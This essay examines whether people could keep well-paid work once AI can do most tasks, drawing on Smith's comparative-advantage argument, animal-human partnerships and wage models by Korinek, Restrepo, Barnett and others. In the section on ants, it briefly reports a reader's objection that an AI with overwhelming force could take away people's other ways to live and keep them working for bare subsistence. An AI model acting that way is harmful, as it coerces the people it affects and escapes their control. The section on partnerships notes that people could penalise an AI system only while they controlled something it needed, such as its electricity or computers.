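Noah Smith, an economics writer, gives the best-known version of the optimistic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He thinks that even if AI becomes better than people at every task, most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like those of 2024.

One of Smith's examples is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He still employs the secretary, because his time is limited and he can't make deals while typing. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit that applies to one producer but not the other. He thinks the constraint for AI is computing power, which AI needs for every task and human brains and muscles don't need at all.

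Suppose an AI using one unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour. If the AI sees the patient, society gets $1,000 and goes without the engineering. If the human sees the patient, the AI can do the engineering, and society gets $2,200 in total. So the human should see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

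AI would also make people richer, and they could spend some of their added income on human work. Smith writes that if output per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

Some readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith answers that having more AI also means producing more, and people will spend what they earn from it. That spending raises the value of AI's best uses, so using AI for anything else always means giving up some of that value, however much AI there is.

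He doesn't think good jobs are guaranteed. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that the owners of AI could outbid others for the energy people need. He thinks horses lost out in a similar way, because they took up city land and people's time. But he notes that energy isn't the only thing that makes chips hard to produce. According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb in the chip industry, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed much less. If costs like these keep computing power scarce, people might stay well paid without government help.

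Smith also worries about the speed of change. If AI took over doctors' work for ten years and people then became the better choice again, few medical schools might be left to train them.

When Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he wrote that many readers had mistaken a possibility for a prediction. He now presents the essay as an argument for some limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. In an August 2026 post, *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he still favoured limits in the long run but warned that a ban now would put many Americans out of work.

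A May 2026 article on Econlib, an economics website, gives another reason to expect computing power to stay scarce. The gates on today's chips, the switches that do the computing, are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide. According to the article, this leaves room for a 140-fold improvement. By comparison, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024.

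This comparison weakens the argument. Chips did not get nearly 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the fall in cost must have come from other things, such as smaller models and better software. Costs could therefore keep falling after transistors stop shrinking. Companies can also build more chips even if they can't make transistors any smaller, and the article accepts that very cheap computing power would pull wages down.

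### Building more computing power

Smith's venture capitalist can't copy himself, but a company that needs more AI can buy more chips. Epoch AI expects the number of AI workers to grow at least as fast as companies can manufacture hardware. The world's computing power already doubles every few years.

Newman put this objection to Smith by email in March 2024. He asked why a society that cared only about wealth would not devote all its resources to "fabs fabs fabs", meaning chip factories. Such a society could cover farmland with solar panels and use the electricity that lights homes to power the construction. Smith replied that comparative advantage protects jobs only if something limits AI in particular, and that whether such a limit will last depends on technology.

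In the emails, which Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he and Smith came to agree that people should have plenty of work if nature or the law limits the supply of AI. They also agreed that without such a limit or redistribution of wealth, a potentially large part of the population could become very poor. Smith added that this poverty would occur only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman doubts that any serious natural limit on the supply of AI will appear.

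Smith's example has a different result if companies can keep adding computing power. Suppose each unit costs them $150. They will add units as long as the next one can earn more than $150, starting with the $2,000 engineering jobs and then taking on less valuable work. Eventually an appointment with an AI doctor costs $150. If five human appointments are as useful as one with the AI, a human doctor can charge at most $30 for each.

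The human doctor may be even worse off, because patients often need only one appointment. The patient gains $850 from the AI's appointment, which is worth $1,000 to her and costs $150. She would gain only $200 from the human's, even if it were free.

Smith is right that using AI as a doctor still has an opportunity cost, since the same computing power could earn $150 elsewhere. But that cost may not be enough to keep human pay high, because extra spending raises the value of computing power only until companies have built enough to meet the demand.

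A lot depends on what happens to the $150 as companies expand. If it rises because chip factories become harder to build, a human doctor can charge more. If it rises because land and energy are running short, she can also charge more, but her food and housing cost more too.

In Restrepo's model in *We Won't Be Missed*, a worker's pay settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Pay stays above zero but does not keep growing with the economy. Restrepo also points out that people and AI need not end up in separate jobs.

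### Whether the result applies to horses

A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), asked where the theory breaks down if it doesn't apply to horses. People still disagree about the answer.

Some see horses as a case where comparative advantage failed. Horses still had a comparative advantage after 1920, but it did not save them. In a 2013 list of the theory's limitations, which Smith quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "They do indeed send horses to the glue factory, so to speak." On this view, it is a mistake to assume that every worker survives whether or not its work covers its upkeep.

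Others reply that the theory does not apply to horses, because horses did not trade with farmers. They couldn't turn down work and did not own their own bodies. In the example with the neighbour, the two men both gain from a trade in which the horse has no say.

I think Ricardo's result covers only those who are free to refuse a trade, as horses were not, but this freedom makes less difference than it may seem. Suppose a horse had owned itself and sold its own ploughing. Tractors would still have pushed the price of ploughing an acre down to $1, and the horse would still have needed $1.50 a day. Being free to refuse would not have made its work worth any more. Owning a few acres of pasture would have helped, because the horse could then have turned down the work and lived on the grass.

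People do own themselves, so the result applies to them as long as others respect that. Someone with land or savings is like the horse with the pasture. Someone with only her labour to sell can refuse a wage too low to live on, but then she needs other people to support her.

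## When partnerships between species last and when they end

Unlike a working horse, a wild animal has no owner, so it can refuse to deal with people. People still trade with hardly any wild animals. A common reply to the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them is that people don't trade with ants.

### Why people do not trade with ants

Grace (2023), writing on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, thinks ants could do work that people want, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue to a crack that no human hand can reach. People can't get this work by force, which only lets them kill the ants and take back a few crumbs. Grace therefore disagrees with the usual explanation for why people don't trade with ants, which is that ants are too weak to bargain and have nothing people want.

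An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace allows $5, in case the ants want more than their upkeep. Meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh about 50 grams. So a million ants could clean the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. Using ants should be an even better deal for pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, which are much harder for people to clean.

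These are rough guesses, and they leave out the cost of supervising a million ants. But Grace's argument requires only that ants' work be worth more than their sugar in some jobs, and it probably would be. She argues that the trade doesn't happen because people can't tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even if people could tell ants only that leaving the kitchen would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

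AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. Grace also doubts that a much smarter AI would be unable to talk to people, since useful deals often need only simple ideas.

Grace concedes that the comparison with ants is also flawed in a way that is worse for people. Ants can do many things people can't, but AI systems will probably be able to do everything people can at some point. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, so people might keep some niche jobs for a while.

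Some of her readers objected that an AI with overwhelming force could give people just enough food and entertainment to keep them working, and take away every other way to live. Another objection was that human bodies and brains are the best tools for very few purposes, so an AI that kept people only for their work would eventually replace them. A reader on the other side pointed out that AI still depends on people for everything it does, and asked how that dependence would end.

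The objection about replacement applies to the ants too. If a cleaning robot cost $2 a day, the cafeteria would not pay the ants even $3 worth of sugar, however well they understood the offer.

### Birds that lead people to honey

People cooperate with a few wild animals. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, eats beeswax, but bees can sting it to death. People can smoke out the bees and chop open the nest, but they have trouble finding nests. The bird gets their attention with a chattering call and flies from tree to tree until it reaches a nest. The people take the honey and the bird eats the wax. A Portuguese missionary described this in 1588, after seeing one of the birds nibble the candles in his church, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016).

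The Yao people of northern Mozambique call honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016) tested whether the call works in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*. Spottiswoode walked with two Yao honey hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each, while a loudspeaker played the honey-hunting call, ordinary human words or dove sounds every seven seconds. The honey-hunting call raised the chance that a bird would guide them from about 33% to 66%, and the chance that it would lead them to a bees' nest from 17% to 54%. The team also followed 97 hunts led by birds, 73 of which reached at least one nest, according to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*.

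The Hadza people of northern Tanzania whistle instead. Spottiswoode and Wood played both signals in both places for *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023). In Tanzania, birds came to guide on 82% of searches with the Hadza whistle and 24% with the Yao call. In Mozambique, they came on 73% of searches with the Yao call and 26% with the Hadza whistle. The two sounds carried about equally well in both landscapes, so the birds have probably learned what the local signal means.

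Nest-finding rates among Hadza hunters support Grace's point about communication. The hunters find 3.3 nests an hour with a bird's help and 0.5 without it. Spottiswoode and Wood calculate that a hunter in the Hadza area who whistled could expect to find 2.8 nests an hour, while one who used the Yao call could expect only 1.2.

Honey hunters differ in how much wax they leave for honeyguides. The Yao set it out for the birds, sometimes on a bed of leaves. The Hadza bury or burn much of it because they believe a hungry bird will soon guide them again. The birds keep guiding both groups. As in Ricardo's example, the fact that both sides gain doesn't determine how much each side gets.

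### When people can buy sugar

People probably once hunted honey with honeyguide birds across much of sub-Saharan Africa. The practice has disappeared from many places in recent generations, according to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal et al., 2022). Some people now keep bees in hives or get sugar elsewhere. Others lost access to the land when it became a national park, or went to school or took other jobs instead of learning to hunt honey. In many places the birds still offer to guide people, but nobody follows. Anecdotal reports suggest that where people stopped following several generations ago, the birds have mostly stopped offering.

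The partnership is still strong in the Mozambican reserve where Spottiswoode worked. *When wax wanes*, a study of what happens to the beeswax there, notes that the area has few beekeepers and people have little cash for buying sugar. We would expect this if cheap substitutes end partnerships, but we can't separate the effect of sugar from everything else that makes the place unusual by looking at one remote reserve.

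Eswatini is a good test because it is Africa's third-largest producer of cane sugar. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 80 honey hunters, 77 of whom had used honeyguides. The researchers found most of them through a radio advertisement for honey hunters, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is, but they do show why people do it. Only 15% relied much on selling honey. Most had learned as boys while herding cattle, and many continue in their spare time as adults. Of the 80, 56 expected people and honeyguides to keep working together, although 30 of those 56 expected a decline.

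So a partnership can outlast its economic purpose if one side enjoys it, much as riding has kept some horses in demand.

A honeyguide that loses its human partners loses much less than a horse did, because it never relied on people for its upkeep. It gets most of its food from insects, so it can live without being useful to people. The species is widespread and not threatened.

### Dolphins that fish with people

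In Laguna, in southern Brazil, fishers with hand-thrown nets have worked with wild bottlenose dolphins for more than a century. The water is too murky for the fishers to see the mullet they want to catch. The dolphins herd the fish toward the shore, and the fishers throw their nets when the dolphins make a distinctive movement, often a sudden deep dive.

Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, recorded fishers and dolphins catching mullet together for 267 hours over 44 days, using drones, underwater sonar and microphones, and GPS wristbands on the fishers. When dolphins were present, the odds that a thrown net would catch any mullet were 17 times as high, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 4 to 300 times. Of the 4,955 mullet caught, 86% came from nets that fishers threw at the right time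 and place after a dolphin's signal.

Well-timed cooperation between dolphins and fishers had 2.44 times as large an effect on the fishers' catch as the number of mullet in the water, according to *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* (Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers counted the fish on sonar over 14 days in 2018 to check whether dolphins and fishers simply turn up when there are many fish.

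Nobody has measured how many fish the dolphins catch, but sonar videos show them pulling mullet out of the nets, and after a well-timed throw they make more of the rapid clicks that dolphins use when closing in on prey. Over 12 years of surveys, Cantor and colleagues also found that dolphins that fished with people had a survival rate about 13% higher than the others. Extra food may also have helped, but the researchers point to the time these dolphins spend near the fishing beach, away from illegal nets elsewhere in the lagoon. Dolphins that did not cooperate were 3.3 times as likely to get caught in fishing gear.

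Mullet are becoming scarcer, probably in part because of overfishing, and dolphins and fishers now work together less often. Cantor and colleagues simulated what would happen if the mullet stock collapsed. Fishers had less reason to wait for dolphins, the dolphins spent more time among dangerous illegal nets, and the partnership died out within 40 to 60 years. It survived when fishers were given an incentive to continue and the nets were removed, but neither measure was enough alone. The result depends on how quickly fishers are assumed to lose interest, which is hard to predict.

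The end of this partnership would be worse for the dolphins than the loss of honey hunting is for honeyguides, which can go back to eating insects when people buy sugar instead. The dolphins have to share the lagoon with people who now fish in ways that kill them.

Outsiders ended several other partnerships, and the animals' usefulness to their human partners did not protect them. At Twofold Bay in Australia, orcas herded whales toward human whalers and got a share of the meat for nearly a century. Then European settlers killed two of the orcas, and many of the rest left. Whalers were also killing off the whales, and exploding harpoons made the orcas' help less necessary. On the North American plains, where Indigenous hunters are thought to have hunted bison with wolves, settlers killed the wolves and the bison and killed or drove out the hunters. Van der Wal and colleagues think outside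 interference was the main reason past partnerships ended.

### Choosing partners and punishing cheats

Since the 1990s, the biologists Peter Hammerstein and Ronald Noë have developed biological market theory, which treats cooperation between organisms as trade among parties that can choose their partners. A human trader can sue someone who breaks a contract, but *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) points out that other species have no police or judges, so their trades usually last only if each side does better by keeping to the deal than by cheating.

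How much partners do for each other depends partly on whether they can choose other partners. In an experiment with wild vervet monkeys, researchers enabled one low-ranking female to provide food for her group, and the others groomed her in return. When a second female could also provide food, they groomed the first one less. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish, sometimes bite off more than they should, and they give worse service to fish that can't easily reach another cleaner. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* reports that low-ranking females similarly did less foraging for their own nest when they had more nests they could move to.

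People could be in either position with AI. Someone who can choose among competing AI services is like a fish with several cleaners nearby. Someone selling work that AI can also do is like the first vervet after the second one starts providing food, except that the person could be competing with millions of AI workers.

Partner choice can also help cheats. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, notes that a cheat can exploit one partner after another unless they detect it in time or it loses a lot by changing partners.

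Some species penalise cheating directly. The yucca moth pollinates yucca flowers and lays its eggs in them, and its larvae eat some of the seeds. If a moth lays too many eggs in a flower, the plant drops the flower and the larvae die. Soybeans feed bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen. When researchers kept the bacteria in air without nitrogen, so they had none to supply, the plants sent fewer resources to those roots. Neither plant has to understand cheating to respond this way, and Hammerstein and Noë think the yucca's response began as a general tendency to stop feeding damaged flowers.

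Honey hunters have a different safeguard, a belief in punishment that may work even if the punishment is imaginary. All 77 hunters who used honeyguides in Eswatini said they reward the bird, and 61 believed that an unrewarded bird would take revenge, most often by leading someone to a snake or another danger. *To Bees or Not to Bees*, a study of Yao honey hunters, concludes that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to other animals, but probably not as punishment. Two of the hunters in Eswatini suspected that adults tell boys the story to make sure they reward the bird.

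The bullhorn acacia, a tree, also trades with ants. It gives certain ants hollow thorns to live in and nectar to eat, and the ants attack animals that try to eat the tree. Over many generations each has come to depend on the other. The nectar contains almost no sucrose, which makes it unattractive to other ants, and the resident ants can no longer digest sucrose. The tree has lost the chemical defences that related trees have in their leaves. The two species didn't need to negotiate because evolution had time to fit what each supplies to what the other needs, but communication matters much more between parties that have only just met.

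### Cheating or leaving

*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) describes three ways a mutualism, a relationship between species that benefits both, can break down. One species may start harming the other, switch to a new partner, or stop cooperating altogether.

Partnerships between species may end more often because one partner leaves than because one cheats, though much of the theory has focused on cheating. In 2006, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms reviewed the family trees of many cooperating species and found relatively few that had become parasites and more that had returned to living independently.

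Plants and root fungi have one of the oldest partnerships between species, in which the fungi supply minerals in exchange for carbohydrates. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate occasions on which plants lost this partnership completely. The loss was stable only when the plants had other partners in their roots or had evolved another way to get nutrients.

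If people's relations with AI followed this pattern, the greater danger would be that AI systems, or the companies that own them, find a substitute for people without breaking any agreement. Plants took millions of years to evolve their substitutes, but engineers are already trying to build substitutes for human work.

### Four conditions for a lasting partnership

The cases suggest four conditions. Natural selection can help bring them about between species, but people and AI systems have no long evolutionary history together.

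1. **Each side can tell what the other wants.** Honeyguides seem to have an inborn tendency to guide people, and they learn the local call. Developers have already met this condition for AI by training it on human language.

2. **Neither side can get the same service more cheaply elsewhere.** Honey hunting has faded in places where people turned to other sources of sugar. Selection can make partners depend on each other, as with acacias and their ants, but it can also produce substitutes, as it did for plants that lost their fungi. AI developers are working to make AI a cheaper source of most services. People would keep an advantage where customers want a human being, or where the law reserves a job for people or limits the supply of AI.

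3. **The benefits cover each side's upkeep.** An acacia provides its ants with food and shelter, while a honeyguide can mostly feed itself and needs only enough wax to make the trip worthwhile. Selection weeds out partners that lose by cooperating, but it doesn't guarantee them a living. If AI pushed wages below the cost of living, people would need income from property or public support, and both depend on law.

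4. **Cheating costs more than it gains.** Selection gave yuccas and soybeans ways to stop feeding a bad partner. With AI, developers would have to build systems that keep agreements and let people detect when they don't, and courts would have to be able to enforce contracts against the systems or their owners. A yucca can penalise a moth because the moth's larvae need the flower. People could penalise an AI system only while they controlled something it needed, such as its electricity or its computers.

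## Human wages when AI labour can be copied

Whether people could live on their earnings alongside AI systems depends on what happens to wages once a company can add workers by buying computers. Economic models predict very different wages, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what else can grow along with the AI workers.

### A thousand times as many workers

Korinek describes three eras with three formulas. Before the Industrial Revolution, output was Y = A F(T, L), where A is the level of technology, T is land, L is labour, and F is whatever recipe combines them. In the industrial age, capital such as machines and buildings (K) took the place of land as labour's main partner, so the formula became Y = A F(K, L). With AGI and equally capable robots, Korinek expects

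Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M is the AI systems and robots that can do people's work. Adding M to L makes the two perfect substitutes, so an extra machine is worth exactly as much as an extra person. Pay then depends on how scarce people and machines are together, and companies can keep building machines.

How far pay falls depends on the other inputs. Suppose a valley's harvest in tonnes is

Y = T^(1/3) N^(2/3)

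where T is acres of land and N is the number of workers, human or AI. Doubling both the land and the workers doubles the harvest, while doubling only the workers raises it by about 59%. In a competitive market, the workers together receive two-thirds of the harvest and the landowners a third.

| | People | AI workers | Acres | Harvest (tonnes) | Wage (tonnes) | People's share of the harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
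| Before AI | 1,000 | 0 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 67% |
| More workers, same land | 1,000 | 999,000 | 27,000 | 300,000 | 0.2 | 0.07% |
| More workers, more land | 1,000 | 999,000 | 27 million | 3 million | 2 | 0.07% |

If the workforce grows a thousandfold while the land stays fixed, the harvest grows a hundredfold and the wage falls from two tonnes a year to 0.2, less than the one tonne a person needs to live. If the land grows a thousandfold too, the wage stays at two tonnes. People's share of the harvest shrinks to the same tiny fraction in both cases, which is relative displacement, but their pay falls in absolute terms only when the land is fixed.

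Better technology can restore the wage, just as extra land can. If the valley can't expand but its farming methods become ten times as productive, the wage returns to two tonnes. The wage also falls less when the fixed input, here land, is less important to production. If landowners received a tenth of the harvest instead of a third, a thousandfold increase in workers would only halve the wage.

### Why total wages might not fall

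Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages, but not about people's share of income. He assumes that computers can do any job given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Some jobs need much more computing power than others.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming ever more expensive. He suggests that this includes arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

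Computers eventually do some or all of the bottleneck work. Suppose that only people delivered goods and computers did everything else. Factories could double their output repeatedly, but deliveries could not keep up. The price of a delivery would rise until it was worth using computing power to make deliveries. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because a fixed number of people can't supply a need that keeps growing.

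Once AI can do a person's work, that work is worth the cost of the computing power it saves. If a translator does in an hour what would take three units of computing power, and a unit sells for $10, she earns $30 an hour. People in supplementary jobs that computers have not taken over earn less than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, because otherwise employers would switch to computers.

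The labour share goes to zero because computing power grows and the number of people doesn't. Suppose all the world's workers together can do as much work as 100 units of computing power. If the economy also has 100 units of computing power, workers receive at most half of all income. Once it has 9,900 units, they receive at most 1%. Their pay has not fallen, but nearly all the growth in income has gone to the owners of computers.

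Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers about 10^21, and that computers in the distant future might reach 10^54. By these figures, today's computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which would put his end state a long way off. But an AI system may be able to do a person's job with far less computing than a brain uses. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a leading model at once.

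Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that total wages hold up. Suppose the average person produced $50,000 a year before AI. If a small, representative group of workers left the AI economy and worked without AI, as people did before, they would again produce $50,000 each. If they had been adding only $40,000 each to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But in a perfectly competitive market, no such move can raise output, because someone would already have made it. So the workers must have been adding, and earning, at least $50,000 on average.

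### Where the two models part

The thought experiment works only if the people in the zone need nothing that the AI economy could also use. In the valley, ten people who wanted to farm as before would need 270 acres to grow 30 tonnes. The rent on that land was 10 tonnes a year but rises to 1,000 tonnes with a million workers in the valley, so the ten are better off taking the wage of 0.2 tonnes.

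Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if inputs other than people and computing power are also scarce. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that combined wages and rents would still rise. In the valley, they rise from 3,000 tonnes to 100,200, but landowners receive 100,000 of that, so the increase helps people only if they own land.

Restrepo's guarantee also has a low baseline, since it compares wages with those in an economy with no computing power. In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than their marginal product.

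The guarantee covers only the total, so some people could lose a great deal. In Restrepo's model, how painful the change is depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but the know-how is missing, an interpreter might earn a high wage because no computer can do her work, and lose much of it as soon as one can.

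Thompson and colleagues suspect that computing power will be scarce for a long time. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% around 2000 to 8% around 2010. They also cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Events have weakened this case. Epoch AI found that, on tests of maths, science and games, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Thompson and colleagues chose ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which the best AI score was then 16%, as an example of a skill that might need vastly more computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

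### The race between automation and investment

Restrepo focuses mostly on where the economy ends up, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, pay more attention to how it gets there. They divide work into very small tasks and assume that machines take over the simplest first. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of limited use without the rest.

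Automation then raises wages by increasing output, which makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable, but it also lowers wages by crowding people into fewer of those tasks. At first the gain is larger. In one of their examples, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85%. When machines can do 70% of tasks, workers would see their pay rising, with no sign in it that a fall was coming.

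Investment can delay the fall in wages. If an economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, labour stops being scarcer than capital once machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens only once machines can do 91% of tasks. So wages depend on whether people build up capital faster than machines become able to do new tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for these two rates.

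| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
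| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, but workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay. The model's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 in its units, and wages end up at 0.5.

The figure of 0.5 is also what a person in this model would earn with no machines at all, so wages can collapse without contradicting Restrepo's guarantee. People today earn far more than they would without machines, because they work with machines that require human workers. If machines stop requiring them, wages can fall a long way before they reach the minimum he guarantees.

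When Korinek and Suh let AI in their model speed up research as well as production, wages and all other incomes rise. But if they add a fixed input such as minerals, which receives 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital, although there are always some tasks that only people can do.

Nobody knows which scenario is closest to reality, because it is unknown whether human work includes a long tail of tasks that machines can't learn. Korinek and Suh note that a society could also create such a tail by reserving some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people.

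### Could wages fall below subsistence?

A wage can fall by two-thirds and still be enough to live on. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett asks whether wages would fall further than that. He thinks AI workers might at first multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways they need, which would push wages down. This pressure might not last, since AI could also help build railways and invent better ones. Barnett thinks wages could well keep rising for many years after companies start using AGI widely.

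Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers makes labour more abundant relative to land and energy, and technology no longer offsets the resulting fall in wages. In January 2025 he put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

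The long-run argument is hard to fault if AI can do everything and some essential inputs are fixed. But we can't infer much about this century from a limit that applies over 30,000 years. Wages would fall that soon only if technology reached its limits far earlier, or if the number of AI workers grew so fast that even rapid progress couldn't compensate. Barnett's odds are, as he says, guesses about this.

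*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that most people would probably be much better off even if wages collapsed, because they would have income from other sources.

#### Are people and AI too different to compete?

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, objects that Barnett treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. To be a perfect substitute, one AI would have to replace the same number of people in every job. An AI that can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute. Even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other. Tabarrok argues that more AI would therefore make people more productive, because a person who takes on one task frees AI for the tasks it does best.

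He concedes that this doesn't guarantee good wages, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their productivity rises. For example, if the AI costs $20 an hour to run, a human programmer can charge at most 2 cents an hour and an economist at most $10. The programmer should therefore retrain as an economist. But the $10 limit falls along with the cost of the AI, and if that cost drops 13-fold in a year, the limit drops to 77 cents.

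Restrepo's model already includes this kind of difference, since its jobs need different amounts of computing power, but wages in it still have a ceiling. Differences between people and AI protect wages only if AI can't do some important work at an affordable cost, or if computing power stays expensive.

Tabarrok thinks horses had no such protection because engines outperformed them by about the same margin at every job. The history of farming doesn't fit this well, because early tractors could do only some of a horse's jobs. Tractors and horses were therefore imperfect substitutes for decades, which delayed the horses' replacement but did not prevent it.

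#### Do better tools protect people?

Tabarrok's other reply is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors. Farmers still make a living although food has become very cheap, because each farmer now grows much more of it. He adds that ordinary workers have competed with a growing number of people for centuries, many of them more skilled, and their wages rose anyway because technology and capital grew faster than the workforce.

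This is good evidence that a growing workforce needn't lower wages. But the workforce grew slowly, with the world's population rising about eightfold since the early nineteenth century. In the valley, technology would have to become only twice as productive to make up for eight times as many workers. It would have to become ten times as productive to make up for a thousand times as many, and might have to do so within a few decades. AI might speed up progress that much, and Tabarrok's case depends more on whether it does than on the historical record.

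A better tool raises a worker's pay only if employers need that worker to use it. Suppose a new tractor raises the value of a day's driving from $50 to $300. If only people can drive it, farmers will compete for drivers and pay them more. If an AI driver costs $20 a day, farmers will keep adding AI drivers until nobody will pay a person more than $20 a day to drive.

New technology such as canals also made horses more productive, and demand for them held up as long as boats and carts needed something to pull them. People are far more adaptable than horses, so it may take much longer to build machines that can replace them in every new role. Tabarrok expects people to keep moving into higher-level roles until everyone can run a company staffed by AI.

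### When people have to check the work

The head of such a company would still have to check whether the AI staff had done their work properly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this checking will become the scarce task. Having AI do a task keeps getting cheaper as computing power grows, but checking the result takes human time and experience. AI could therefore soon produce far more than people can check.

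Suppose an AI can draft a contract in a minute, but a lawyer needs an hour to check it. A firm with five lawyers working eight hours a day can safely send out 40 contracts a day, however many the AI drafts. Clients who want more will bid up the lawyers' pay. Catalini and colleagues think checking time also explains why AI caught on first for chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge within seconds.

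On this view, pay depends on how easy the results of the work are to measure. If they are easy to measure, pay falls toward the cost of computing, even for prestigious jobs or those that require long training. People earn more if they can judge results that are hard to measure and accept legal responsibility for them.

Catalini and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would be stable. Junior lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting many themselves, so if AI does the drafting, there may be few experienced lawyers in twenty years. The senior lawyers' corrections also become training data for AI that can replace them. And a company that skips checking the AI's work keeps all the savings, while other people bear some of the damage.

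The temptation to skip checking seriously weakens the hope that it will support wages. Companies will pay for human checkers only if customers, insurers or courts make mistakes expensive. AI may also take over much of the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers could share the blind spots of the systems they check, but human checkers miss things too, and a cheaper AI checker doesn't have to be perfect to replace them. Even if human checking stays valuable, it might employ only a few experts.

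Radiology is an encouraging example so far. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 an AI system was beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, reports that demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs in 2025. He attributes this to the variety of real cases and to legal liability, which kept a person involved in every one.

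Garicano thinks people would be displaced as horses were only if three conditions held at once: AI could work without a person, there was more computing power than tasks to use it on, and preparing new tasks for AI cost more than those tasks were worth. Preparation includes specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result.

Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of the problems it tries, so a well-prepared task is worth $80 on average. If preparing a task costs $50, companies will keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce and earns the remaining $30 per task. People then have value because they save computing power. If preparing a task costs $90, nobody creates new ones, spare computing power earns nothing, and only people who can solve problems the AI can't still have work.

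Garicano is right that cheap preparation can keep people employed. But he shows only that their wages would be above zero, and wages above zero may still be too low to live on.

### Pay and jobs in late 2026

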